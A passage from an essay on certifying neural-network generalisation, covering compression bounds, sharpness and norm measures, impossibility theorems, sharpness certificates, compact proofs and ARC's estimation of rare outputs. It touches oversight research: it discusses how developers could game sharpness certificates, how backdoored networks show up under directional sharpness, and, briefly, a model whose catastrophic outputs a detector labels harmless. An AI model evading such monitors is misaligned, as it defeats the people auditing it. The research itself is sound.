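Norton objects that a preference for simpler functions helps only where the facts of the domain match the chosen order of simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that the guarantee holds whether or not they match, so a learner who wants it has a reason to trade fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. His reply is convincing about the gap between training error and true error. But users also want the true error to be low, which requires some function with a low penalty to fit the data well. Whether one does depends on the domain, as Norton says.

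Neither argument explains why large networks often do well on new cases after fitting their training data perfectly, since these networks do not come from a simple class and do not sacrifice any fit. A popular explanation is that training picks the simplest of the many networks that fit, where "simplest" can mean having the smallest weights, the smoothest output or the shortest description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation goes back to the simplicity of individual functions rather than classes, and they know of no theorem showing that functions that are simple in any of these senses generalise better. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method. Someone could try to defend the assumption for a particular domain. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because they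 are good at exploiting the characteristic statistical structure of photographs.

Sterkenburg and colleagues extend the objection to compression bounds. These do concern individual networks, but they are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code, which again depends on the problem. This is a good objection to using the bounds to explain why networks generalise. It is weaker against using them in certificates, because an auditor can measure the length of the compressed file and the training error rather than assume that the network is compressible. If both are small, the guarantee follows, whatever makes the network compressible.

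### What else the guarantee depends on

The bound depends on the number of examples, the accepted risk, the length of the compressed network, its training error, and the assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the source on which people will use the network. Only the length is structural evidence, and it is a single number that does not describe what the network computes. A network that recognises skin cancer from the lesion and one that relies on doctors' ink marks get the same bound if they compress to the same length and make the same number of training errors.

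The assumption that the data are drawn independently is a strong one. Sterkenburg reports that the statistician Peter Grünwald considers it quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. For the language models of Lotfi and colleagues, it limits the guarantee to new documents from the same source as OpenWebText, which excludes conversations with users because they are a different kind of text. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for text cut into chunks of equal length. Those bounds apply only to chunks drawn at random from the existing collection, because chunks from one document are not independent samples of new text.

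Suppose that, of the two adding programs, A takes 100 bits to describe and B, which ignores the hundreds digit, takes 300. Both are right on a million random pairs of operands below 100. With 95% confidence, the compression bound limits A's error on new pairs of this kind to 0.6% and B's to 1.0%. Both limits are correct, since neither program ever fails on such pairs. If the source then changes so that operands range up to 999, B is wrong 99% of the time. A is both shorter and correct, but the theorem does not connect these two facts. In a programming language with a built-in command for B's kind of addition, B could be the shorter program and so have the tighter bound.

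## Measurements of the weights that correlate with generalisation

Researchers have proposed dozens of numbers to compute from the trained weights besides the length of the compressed file. Many come from generalisation bounds that are vacuous for real networks. Researchers hope that, even without a useful bound, networks with lower values will have a smaller generalisation gap (the error on new inputs from the training source minus the training error).

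### Norms and margins

A norm measures how large the weights are. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, adds up the routes and takes the square root:

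path norm = √(Σ over paths of Π *w*² along the path)

A network with one hidden unit and output *v* × max(0, *ux*) multiplies positive inputs by 6 when *u* = 2 and *v* = 3. With these weights, its Frobenius norm is √13, or about 3.6, and its path norm is 6.

Small norms rule out functions that swing wildly between training examples, which is the usual reason for expecting them to accompany good generalisation. But an engineer can multiply a classifier's last layer by ten without changing any of its answers, because the highest score stays the highest. Theorists therefore often divide a norm by the margin, the lead of the correct class *y* over its closest rival:

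γ(*x*) = *f*(*x*)[*y*] − max over *j* ≠ *y* of *f*(*x*)[*j*]

Here *f*(*x*)[*j*] is the network's score for class *j*. If a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 2.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, use a simpler classifier, the support vector machine, to show when a norm is informative. A support vector machine draws a flat boundary between two classes, using the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A bound on its error grows with the norm of those weights. Yet the error depends only on where the boundary lies, so halving all the weights after training halves the norm without changing any answer. The norm is informative only when it is set by this learning rule, which produces small weights when the classes lie far apart.

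### Sharpness and the rescaling argument

Sharpness is how far the training loss *L* can rise when somebody perturbs the weights *w* by at most a distance ρ:

*S*(*w*) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*w* + ε) − *L*(*w*)

A minimum of the loss is flat if its sharpness is low. The argument that flat minima generalise resembles the argument that short descriptions do, since weights that tolerate perturbation can be written down less precisely, and therefore more briefly.

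Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that sharpness, defined this way, can change when the function does not. Suppose the small network above has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 6, and its loss is the squared error (*uv* − 6)². Multiplying *u* by ten and dividing *v* by ten gives *u* = 20 and *v* = 0.3. The function is the same for every input, because the unit passes a tenfold larger number to a tenfold smaller weight. But with the original weights, adding 0.1 to *v* changes the output from 6 to 6.2, for a loss of 0.04, and with the new weights it changes the output to 8, for a loss of 4. With ρ = 0.1, sharpness rises from 0.13 to 4.0.

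Larger factors can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp. Dinh and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the curvature of the loss in networks with one hidden layer of such units, and the argument extends to deeper networks. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, it is infinite for every minimum they consider, so it cannot be used to rank them.

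Later "magnitude-aware" measures of sharpness avoid the rescaling problem by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. If each weight may change by up to 10%, the small network's output reaches at most 7.26, whether its weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3. Experiments are needed to tell whether these measures track generalisation.

### Heavy tails and the local learning coefficient

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a measure that needs no data. For a layer whose weights form a matrix *W* with *N* rows, they compute the eigenvalues *s* of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, which describe how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. If the weights are random, the eigenvalues stay within a narrow range. In trained networks, a few are often much larger than the rest, and their frequency falls off roughly as a power law:

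*p*(*s*) ∝ *s*^(−α)

Doubling *s* cuts the frequency to a quarter when α = 2 and to a sixteenth when α = 4. Martin and Mahoney treat a heavy tail, with α not far above 2, as a sign of a well-trained layer.

A measure computed without data cannot reflect which answers are right. Swapping the rows of the last layer that produce the scores for "cat" and "dog" leaves every eigenvalue the same, but the network then labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. At most, α can help compare networks that are already known to fit their task.

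The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of theirs. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

where *c* and *m* are constants and λ is the coefficient. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost equally well. If the loss is an ordinary bowl in *d* weights, λ is *d*/2. The small network has two weights, but its loss is zero all along the curve *uv* = 6. The settings within ε of zero form a strip along this curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. It is 1/2 at both pairs of weights, so rescaling does not affect it.

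Watanabe's theory also connects λ to generalisation. If a forecaster averages over all weight settings by Bayes's rule, its expected excess loss on new cases is about λ/*n* for a large number *n* of training examples. The result applies to this average, whereas engineers use the single setting that training produced. Researchers also have to estimate λ for large networks, which they do by sampling weights near the trained ones and multiplying the average rise in loss by *n*/ln *n*.

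### Comparisons across thousands of networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width and learning rate, with three options for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 until the loss was about 0.01. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and computed about 40 measures.

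They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so guessing gives 0. A measure can score well by reflecting a single influential choice, such as depth. One that recorded only a network's depth would reach 0.362. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differ in only one choice and averaged the results over the seven choices. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this second score.

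| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ when one choice varies |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Plain sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

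The best measure in the table ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The bound from spectral norms ranked about 23% correctly, so the network with the worse value usually generalised better. Even plain sharpness ranked networks in the wrong order on average when they differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training (τ = −0.359).

Dziugaite and colleagues object that averages can hide failures. They compared pairs of training set-ups that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers rather than three, and trained each set-up with ten random seeds. They excluded pairs whose generalisation gaps were too close to tell apart. Across about 1.6 million rankings, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of set-ups. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many mispredicted the effect of changing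 depth in most cases.

Several measures did well on most set-ups, so they can still be useful even though they fail on others. But an auditor checking a single network needs to know whether the measure works for that network's set-up, and a good average across set-ups does not show this.

Researchers can also tune a measure to the networks they developed it on. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, designed a contest to guard against this by judging the winners on four private groups of networks. Entrants submitted code that computed one number from a trained network and its training data. The task was hard because two networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy could differ by up to 20 points on test data. An entry scored well if its ranking of two networks helped predict which had the larger gap between training and test accuracy, beyond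 what could be predicted from the training choices alone.

More recent work makes the path norm look less dependable than it did in 2019. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on up to 50,000 small pictures of clothing and changed one training choice at a time. With stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure, the path norm fell steadily from about 100,000 as the training set grew. With Adam, another standard procedure, it was near 0.1 and followed no steady trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000. Test error barely differed between these versions. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm also kept rising after the network had fitted every training example.

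A measure from PAC-Bayes theory was steadier under such changes, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although their test errors differed widely. Zhang and Louis ranked the three datasets correctly with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. But this bound does not use the trained weights, so two networks with the same architecture that fit the same data get the same value, even if one generalises much worse.

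### Why no such measure is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. Suppose a domain has 1,000 images, each with one of two labels, and a network flexible enough to fit any labelling has trained on 500 of them without error. If the other 500 labels all match the network's answers, its true error is 0. If those labels were set by coin flips, it gets about 250 wrong and its true error is about 25%. The network and the training examples are the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from them is the same too. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 points in either case.

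The theorem generalises this example. If a class of functions has a large VC dimension *d* and the training set has at most *d*/2 examples, no estimate computed from the learned function and the training set is always within about 1/8 of the true error. Every such estimate fails for a large share of the possible combinations of learning algorithm and labelling.

A second theorem lets the estimate use a complete description of the training procedure. If training involves no randomness, anyone could recompute the weights from that description. Even so, for sufficiently rich classes of functions, an algorithm that learns some functions well cannot have an estimate that is accurate for every source. In one example with eleven possible answers, an estimate comes within 45 percentage points of the true error at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two possible errors.

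These results concern measures that are supposed to be tight for every source of data. They do not show that sharpness is a poor guide for ordinary training on photographs, and they do not apply to held-out tests, which use new examples. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may disagree about which published bounds the first theorem covers. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for such flexible networks state which sources it is tight for, or what it assumes about the learning algorithm. Either statement would be a bridging assumption that others could examine.

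### Certifying a model by its directional sharpness

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, propose to issue certificates based on a measure of this kind. Directional sharpness tests whether a network stays in a flat region when somebody keeps disturbing it:

1. Start from the trained weights and use a public random seed to draw a small batch of training examples.
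2. Record the sharpness *s* on this batch, approximated by ρ times the size of the loss gradient, and the loss *L*.
3. Move the weights by one step of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat minima, and repeat with a new batch.
4. After a few steps, report the standard deviation of ln(*s*²/*L*). Lower values count as better.

The developer uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The verifier has the model but not the training data. The proof shows that the model's directional sharpness, computed on a dataset the developer has committed to, is below a published limit. A false claim passes with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Tan and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 89 minutes for the VGG-11 network, compared with more than 13 years for a proof that the developer had carried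 out the whole training correctly.

They say that the certificate verifies the value of the measure but does not prove its link to the generalisation gap. Their theorems connect the measure only to the stability of a minimum under sharpness-aware steps, in a simplified model of the network. The evidence linking the measure to the generalisation gap is empirical. Over 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness reached a τ of about 0.71, which means it ranked about 86% of pairs correctly. The best earlier sharpness measure reached 0.58.

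Tan and colleagues also compared sound networks with faulty ones that had the same accuracy on the verifier's test. Directional sharpness was about 16 times higher for a network with a backdoor, and about 12 times higher for one trained on images where a coloured square often gave away the label. Ordinary sharpness separated the pairs much less clearly. However, they computed both measures on the clean training set, while the faulty networks had trained on altered images or labels. Part of the difference may therefore come from giving the verifier better data than the network had. In practice, the scheme relies on someone authenticating the developer's dataset, and Tan and colleagues place attacks with a forged dataset outside its scope.

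The verifier must also choose the limit. They suggest calibrating it on networks of known quality for the same kind of task, since no single limit would suit every task. A developer who knew the seed before finalising the weights could adjust the network to the training examples that determine the result. There are at most 40 of these in the version used for their cost estimate, which takes five steps with eight examples each.

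### From a correlate to a certificate

Calibration can turn a correlation across a population of networks into a certificate for a single network. Suppose an auditor trains networks by one fixed recipe until 300 of them have a sharpness below some limit, and finds that all 300 have a true error below 5%. By the same calculation as for 300 clean test cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the networks from this recipe with sharpness below the limit have a true error of 5% or more. This certifies a new low-sharpness network, on the bridging assumption that it is another random draw from the same recipe. However, the auditor has to train at least 300 networks and needs test data to measure their errors, and could use the same data to test the new network directly.

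The assumption fails if the recipe changes, and the experiments with Adam show that even a small change can be enough. The large comparisons measured the gap only on test images from the training source, so a high τ there is no evidence of a high τ on images from other sources.

Selecting networks for their score is a more serious threat, because a certificate gives developers a reason to do it. If the score is plain sharpness, they don't even need to retrain. Rescaling the small network's weights from 20 and 0.3 to about 2.45 each lowers its sharpness from 4.0 to 0.12 without changing its outputs. Magnitude-aware measures block this rescaling, but a developer can still train for a low value. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied training for flatness (low sharpness) in two-layer networks. In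 some settings, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and training for flatness finds bad ones. In a third group, bad flat networks exist but training for flatness still finds good ones, so something other than flatness must explain why they generalise.

A valid bound, such as the compression bound, stays true under selection, but Gastpar and colleagues show that it must sometimes be very loose. A learner that always picks, from the networks that fit the data, the one with the lowest bound will do badly on some source if the networks are flexible enough. Because the bound is valid, the chosen network's bound must be high there. The function that gives the right answers on that source also fits the data, so its bound is at least as high, although it makes no errors. A measure that no theorem links to the error need not rise when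 the error does, so a developer who searches for low values may find a network that scores well and generalises badly.

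## Proofs and estimates of what a network computes

Some tasks, such as finding the largest of four numbers, have a specification, while others, such as diagnosis, do not. When a task has one, anyone who can work out what a network computes can also work out which inputs it gets right. The main obstacle is the amount of computation this takes.

### Checking every input

The simplest method is to run the network on every possible input. If the four numbers range from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy over the domain and requires no understanding of the network. But each additional number multiplies the work by 64. With ten numbers there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ inputs, and checking them at a million per second would take about 36,500 years.

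### Formal verification

Formal verification tries either to prove that a network has a given property throughout a region of inputs or to find an input in that region that breaks it. Most of this work concerns local robustness, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, an image classifier's answer for a photograph might count as locally robust if it stays the same under any alteration that changes no pixel by more than 1%. A proof of this covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like that one photograph, and the proof doesn't show that the original answer was correct.

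One common technique is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with one input *x* and the output max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), and suppose we want to prove that the output is never negative when *x* is between 0 and 2. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the technique gives a range of −1 to 2 for their difference. The proof fails, although the true output is always between 0 and 1. The computed range is too wide because it pairs the lowest value of each term with the highest value of the other, even though both terms depend on the same *x*.

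Splitting the region at *x* = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second term is 0, so the difference is at least 0. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the difference is again at least 0.

Each split of this kind settles whether one unit is on or off. A network with 300 units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers can often avoid most of the cases, but no known method does so for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in the worst case for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

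Verification is hard because a network can encode a hard logic problem, that of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true. Suppose one clause is "*a* or not *b* or *c*", where the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* range from 0 to 1 and 1 stands for true. Let *s* = *a* + (1 − *b*) + *c*. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − *s*) is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. To rule out values in between, the network also adds max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2*x*) for each input *x*, which reaches 1 only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can equal the number of clauses plus the number of inputs exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether a network's output reaches a given value could therefore solve every problem of this kind quickly.

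NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a trained network may have regularities that make it far easier to analyse. But a verifier designed from the architecture alone has no particular way to exploit them.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues propose to find such regularities by reverse engineering a network, and to use them to shorten a proof. They aim for a lower bound on the network's average accuracy over its whole domain. Their proofs have two parts:

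1. A program, which serves as the verifier, takes any weights for the given architecture and returns a number.
2. A mathematical argument shows that, whatever the weights, this number is never higher than the true accuracy.

Running the program on the trained weights completes the proof, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run measures the proof's length. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short but useless proof, while one that tries every input returns the exact accuracy but takes far longer. Researchers hope that a good explanation of the network could lead to a program that is faster than trying every input and still returns a useful result.

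The explanation only guides the design of the verifier. If the explanation is wrong, the verifier may return a low, loose bound, but the bound is still valid as long as the mathematical argument is sound. This is because Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful value. Researchers more often test an explanation by ablating the components it leaves out and running the network on a sample of inputs.

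They tried this on 151 small transformers that differ only in their random seed. Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, a component that gives each position in the sequence a share of attention and outputs an average of the information there, weighted by those shares. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences.

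Gross and colleagues worked out the method from one network and confirmed it with measurements on all 151. The head gives more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, because each number raises its own score about 22 points above the average score of the others. In the sequence 63, 5, 20, 62, the 63 gets about 77% of the attention and the 62 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 63. The order of the numbers and a direct route that bypasses the head both have little effect. Copying can fail for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

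One verifier uses just part of this explanation:

1. The head passes on a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers cannot do more harm than the worst of them alone. For the sequence 10, 40, 63, 5, it is enough to check sequences with the same largest and last numbers in which the other positions don't mix 10 and 40, such as 10, 10, 63, 5 and 40, 40, 63, 5.
2. The verifier therefore goes through combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. There are fewer than 90,000 of these. For each, it considers the possible numbers of copies and assumes the least favourable order.
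3. It counts the sequences whose correctness follows from these checks, and divides by 16,777,216.

This takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every sequence, and it guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The verifier also proves that the networks are correct on each individual sequence in about 95% of the domain, and this holds however often users enter each sequence. It leaves the remaining 5% undecided, although brute force shows that the networks are right on nearly all of it.

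A random test would support a higher figure. If a network makes errors at the average rate on 10,000 random sequences, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 98.7% on its accuracy, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to sequences drawn uniformly, and it doesn't show which ones the network gets right.

Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 verifiers that bound each part of the network separately and add up the worst cases, instead of going through combinations of three numbers. The table gives the results for some of these verifiers, averaged over the 151 networks.

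| What the verifier does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Goes through combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Goes through combinations of two | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two numbers, with a simplified attention pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
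| Two numbers, with attention and the direct route both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The averaging step doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on *y*. When *y* is 0, the first part is 10 and the second lies between −1 and 1. When *y* is 1, the first part is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives only 0 − 1 = −1. The averaging step moves the second part's average for each *y*, 0 or 10, into the first part. The first part is then 10 for either value of *y*, and the rest of the second lies between −1 and 1, so the bound becomes 9. The step helps because some components of these networks vary a lot with one number and hardly at all with another, which Gross and colleagues knew from reverse engineering the networks.

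The experiment gives some support to the idea that understanding shortens proofs. Gross and colleagues measure how much an explanation leaves unexplained by counting the free quantities still needed to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 scores on each sequence. The verifier that uses three numbers leaves about 16,000, and those that need less computation leave between 4,000 and 8,000. But part of the link with proof length follows from the measure itself, because a verifier with more free quantities usually has more to compute. The simplifications in the last two rows of the table save no operations at this size. In larger networks they would reduce the computation needed to check the simplified parts, but the total computation would still grow about as fast, because the rest of the proof stays the same.

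There is also some evidence that more accurate explanations give tighter bounds. Several verifiers approximate the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. This approximation fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and the same verifier tends to give those networks higher guarantees. In the family of verifiers with the clearest trend, the quality of the approximation accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound.

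### Judging rival explanations

Compact proofs might help to settle disagreements about mechanisms. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a disagreement about networks trained on group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a set of objects into one. Chughtai and others (2023) and Stander and others (2024) reverse engineered such networks. Both explanations appeared valid, but Wu and others pointed out that the mechanisms they propose are inconsistent with each other.

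Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy, and find compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi wrote part of one of the proofs for Gross and colleagues, so the assessment is not fully independent, but the reasoning is sound. A simple but inaccurate explanation should give a short proof with a poor bound, and one that only lists the network's behaviour should give a long proof with a good bound. Researchers could build a verifier from each rival explanation and compare the bounds reached with equal compute. A high bound would support the explanation behind it, but a low one could result from either a wrong explanation or a clumsy proof.

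The networks that find the largest number are much simpler than language models. Most transformers have several layers and alternate attention heads with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are made of ordinary units. The argument about mixtures of distracting numbers applies only to a single attention layer with no MLP layer, and Gross and colleagues leave networks with MLP layers to future work. Even in their small networks, they could not greatly reduce the computation needed to bound the part that copies numbers.

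### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues consider the way errors combine a more serious obstacle. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several weight matrices. If the verifier multiplies them out and then simplifies the product, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the verifier would then have to assume that the separate errors combine in the most harmful way. That worst case is orders of magnitude worse than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee is trivial.

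A rough calculation shows how quickly worst-case error bounds loosen as layers are added. Suppose a unit adds or subtracts 1,000 inputs, each off by 0.01 in one direction or the other. If every error pushes the total the same way, the total is off by 10. If the directions are random, it is typically off by about 0.3. The worst case is about 32 times the typical one, so a bound that assumes the worst case at each of four such layers will be about a million times too pessimistic.

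Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why errors cancel rather than build up across layers. A proof would then have to follow the errors through the weights in detail, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid. They suggest that researchers might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### The presumption of independence

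The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing such estimates. It starts from the "presumption of independence", a principle that Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022. An estimator treats quantities as unrelated unless there is reason to believe they are related, in which case it revises its estimate.

The payoff can be very large for rare events. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a program that labels an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with probability

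10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Testers who only watched for catastrophic outputs would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find this out. If they knew the structure, they could estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same inputs trigger all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. If no input meets more than one condition, it is 0. A shared cause that operates once in a hundred million cases would make the estimate ten billion times too low, and three million samples would probably not reveal it. In this example, Neyman and colleagues suppose that independence is inferred from an understanding of the network and its inputs, not assumed by default.

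Similar reasoning works inside a network. Let *x* and *y* be independent inputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two units compute *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*), and a third computes max(0, *a* − *b*). The third unit's average output can be estimated without running the network:

1. By a standard formula, *a* and *b* each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their difference therefore has a mean of 0.
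2. If *a* and *b* are independent, the difference has a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. If it also follows a bell curve, its positive part averages 0.40 × √0.68, or about 0.33.
3. The weights show that both units use *x*, and another formula gives *a* and *b* a covariance of 0.18. The variance of the difference falls to 0.68 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.32, and the estimate falls to about 0.23.

The exact answer is 0.18. Accounting for the shared input removed about two thirds of the original error. The rest comes from approximating *a* − *b* with a bell curve, which fits poorly because both units are off for 35% of inputs, making their difference exactly 0.

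### Competing with random sampling

ARC currently aims to match or beat the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. Neyman and colleagues state this aim as the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation that the estimator can use and that is no longer than the weights themselves. Given as much time as sampling needs to reach a certain accuracy, the estimator should be at least as accurate. The full version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

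The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic". Neyman and colleagues don't formally define this, but they illustrate it with a network that has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A mechanistic estimator should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the outputs for only those 100 inputs and nothing in the explanation connects them to the others. For *n* = 20, this estimate is about 0.0001, whereas sampling would give 1.

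Such an estimator avoids the inference that Hume questioned, from examined inputs to unexamined ones, but it still assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out has no systematic effect. If the network does return 1 everywhere, an estimator with this explanation will be almost completely wrong. Neyman and colleagues believe that a better explanation would then exist, because the pattern would be too striking to be a coincidence. Their explanations would be in a formal language and might be as long and as hard for people to read as the weights.

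The idea that a striking pattern must have a short explanation is a conjecture, and ARC has proposed a precise version of it, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest studying it in wide networks whose activation functions average zero, because the outputs of such networks are nearly independent, which makes it clearer what would count as a coincidence.

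Even if good explanations exist, they still have to be found, so Neyman and colleagues also propose a version in which a second program builds the explanation as the weights change during training. This program would take about as long to run as the training, which could double the computation needed to produce a network.

### Results for wide random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights when the inputs follow bell curves. Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation with *a* and *b*. It describes each layer's activations by their means, covariances and further numbers called cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. It then calculates how the next layer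 changes these numbers.

The full list of cumulants would soon become unmanageable, so the method alternates between exact computation steps and steps that simplify the result to keep it small. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this pattern more generally.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to get a mean squared error of ε². In a network whose layers have *n* units each, every run takes time proportional to *n*², so sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, their fastest algorithm achieves the same order of error in time proportional to *n*/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/*n*².

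Wu and colleagues then compared the methods on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using averages over about 17 billion samples as the correct answers. At an equal number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling at the highest order of cumulant tried. But when compared by running time instead of operations, the method often does worse than sampling, because ARC has not optimised the code for its hardware.

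The theorem and the experiments both concern the average error over many random networks, whereas the guarantee for sampling holds for any network and relies only on the random choice of inputs. If the mean squared error over random networks is ε², at most 1% of them can have an error above 10ε. This is reasonable assurance about a network with randomly drawn weights, but it gives no assurance about weights that training or an adversary has selected.

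### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and colleagues' algorithm compares best with sampling when outputs are rare. They replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. The algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. An event with a probability well below one in 5,695 will probably not occur in that many samples, and for such events sampling does worse than guessing 0. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, and it still beat the alternatives down to about two in a hundred million.

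Observing no events in 5,695 tests would limit the probability only to about 0.05%. An estimate of two in a million is hundreds of times lower, so it is much more informative if it is right. However, it is not an upper limit. An estimate of one in two million does not establish that an event happens at most once in a million uses, unless the error of the estimate is also limited for that particular network. The method also takes the definition of the event as given. For the three-condition program, Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that a clever enough model could produce catastrophic outputs that the detector labels as harmless. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would miss these outputs.

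ARC had earlier studied rare outputs with other methods. According to FAR.AI's summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals beat plain sampling in that work too. The team then turned to random networks to develop the theory.

### The effect of depth

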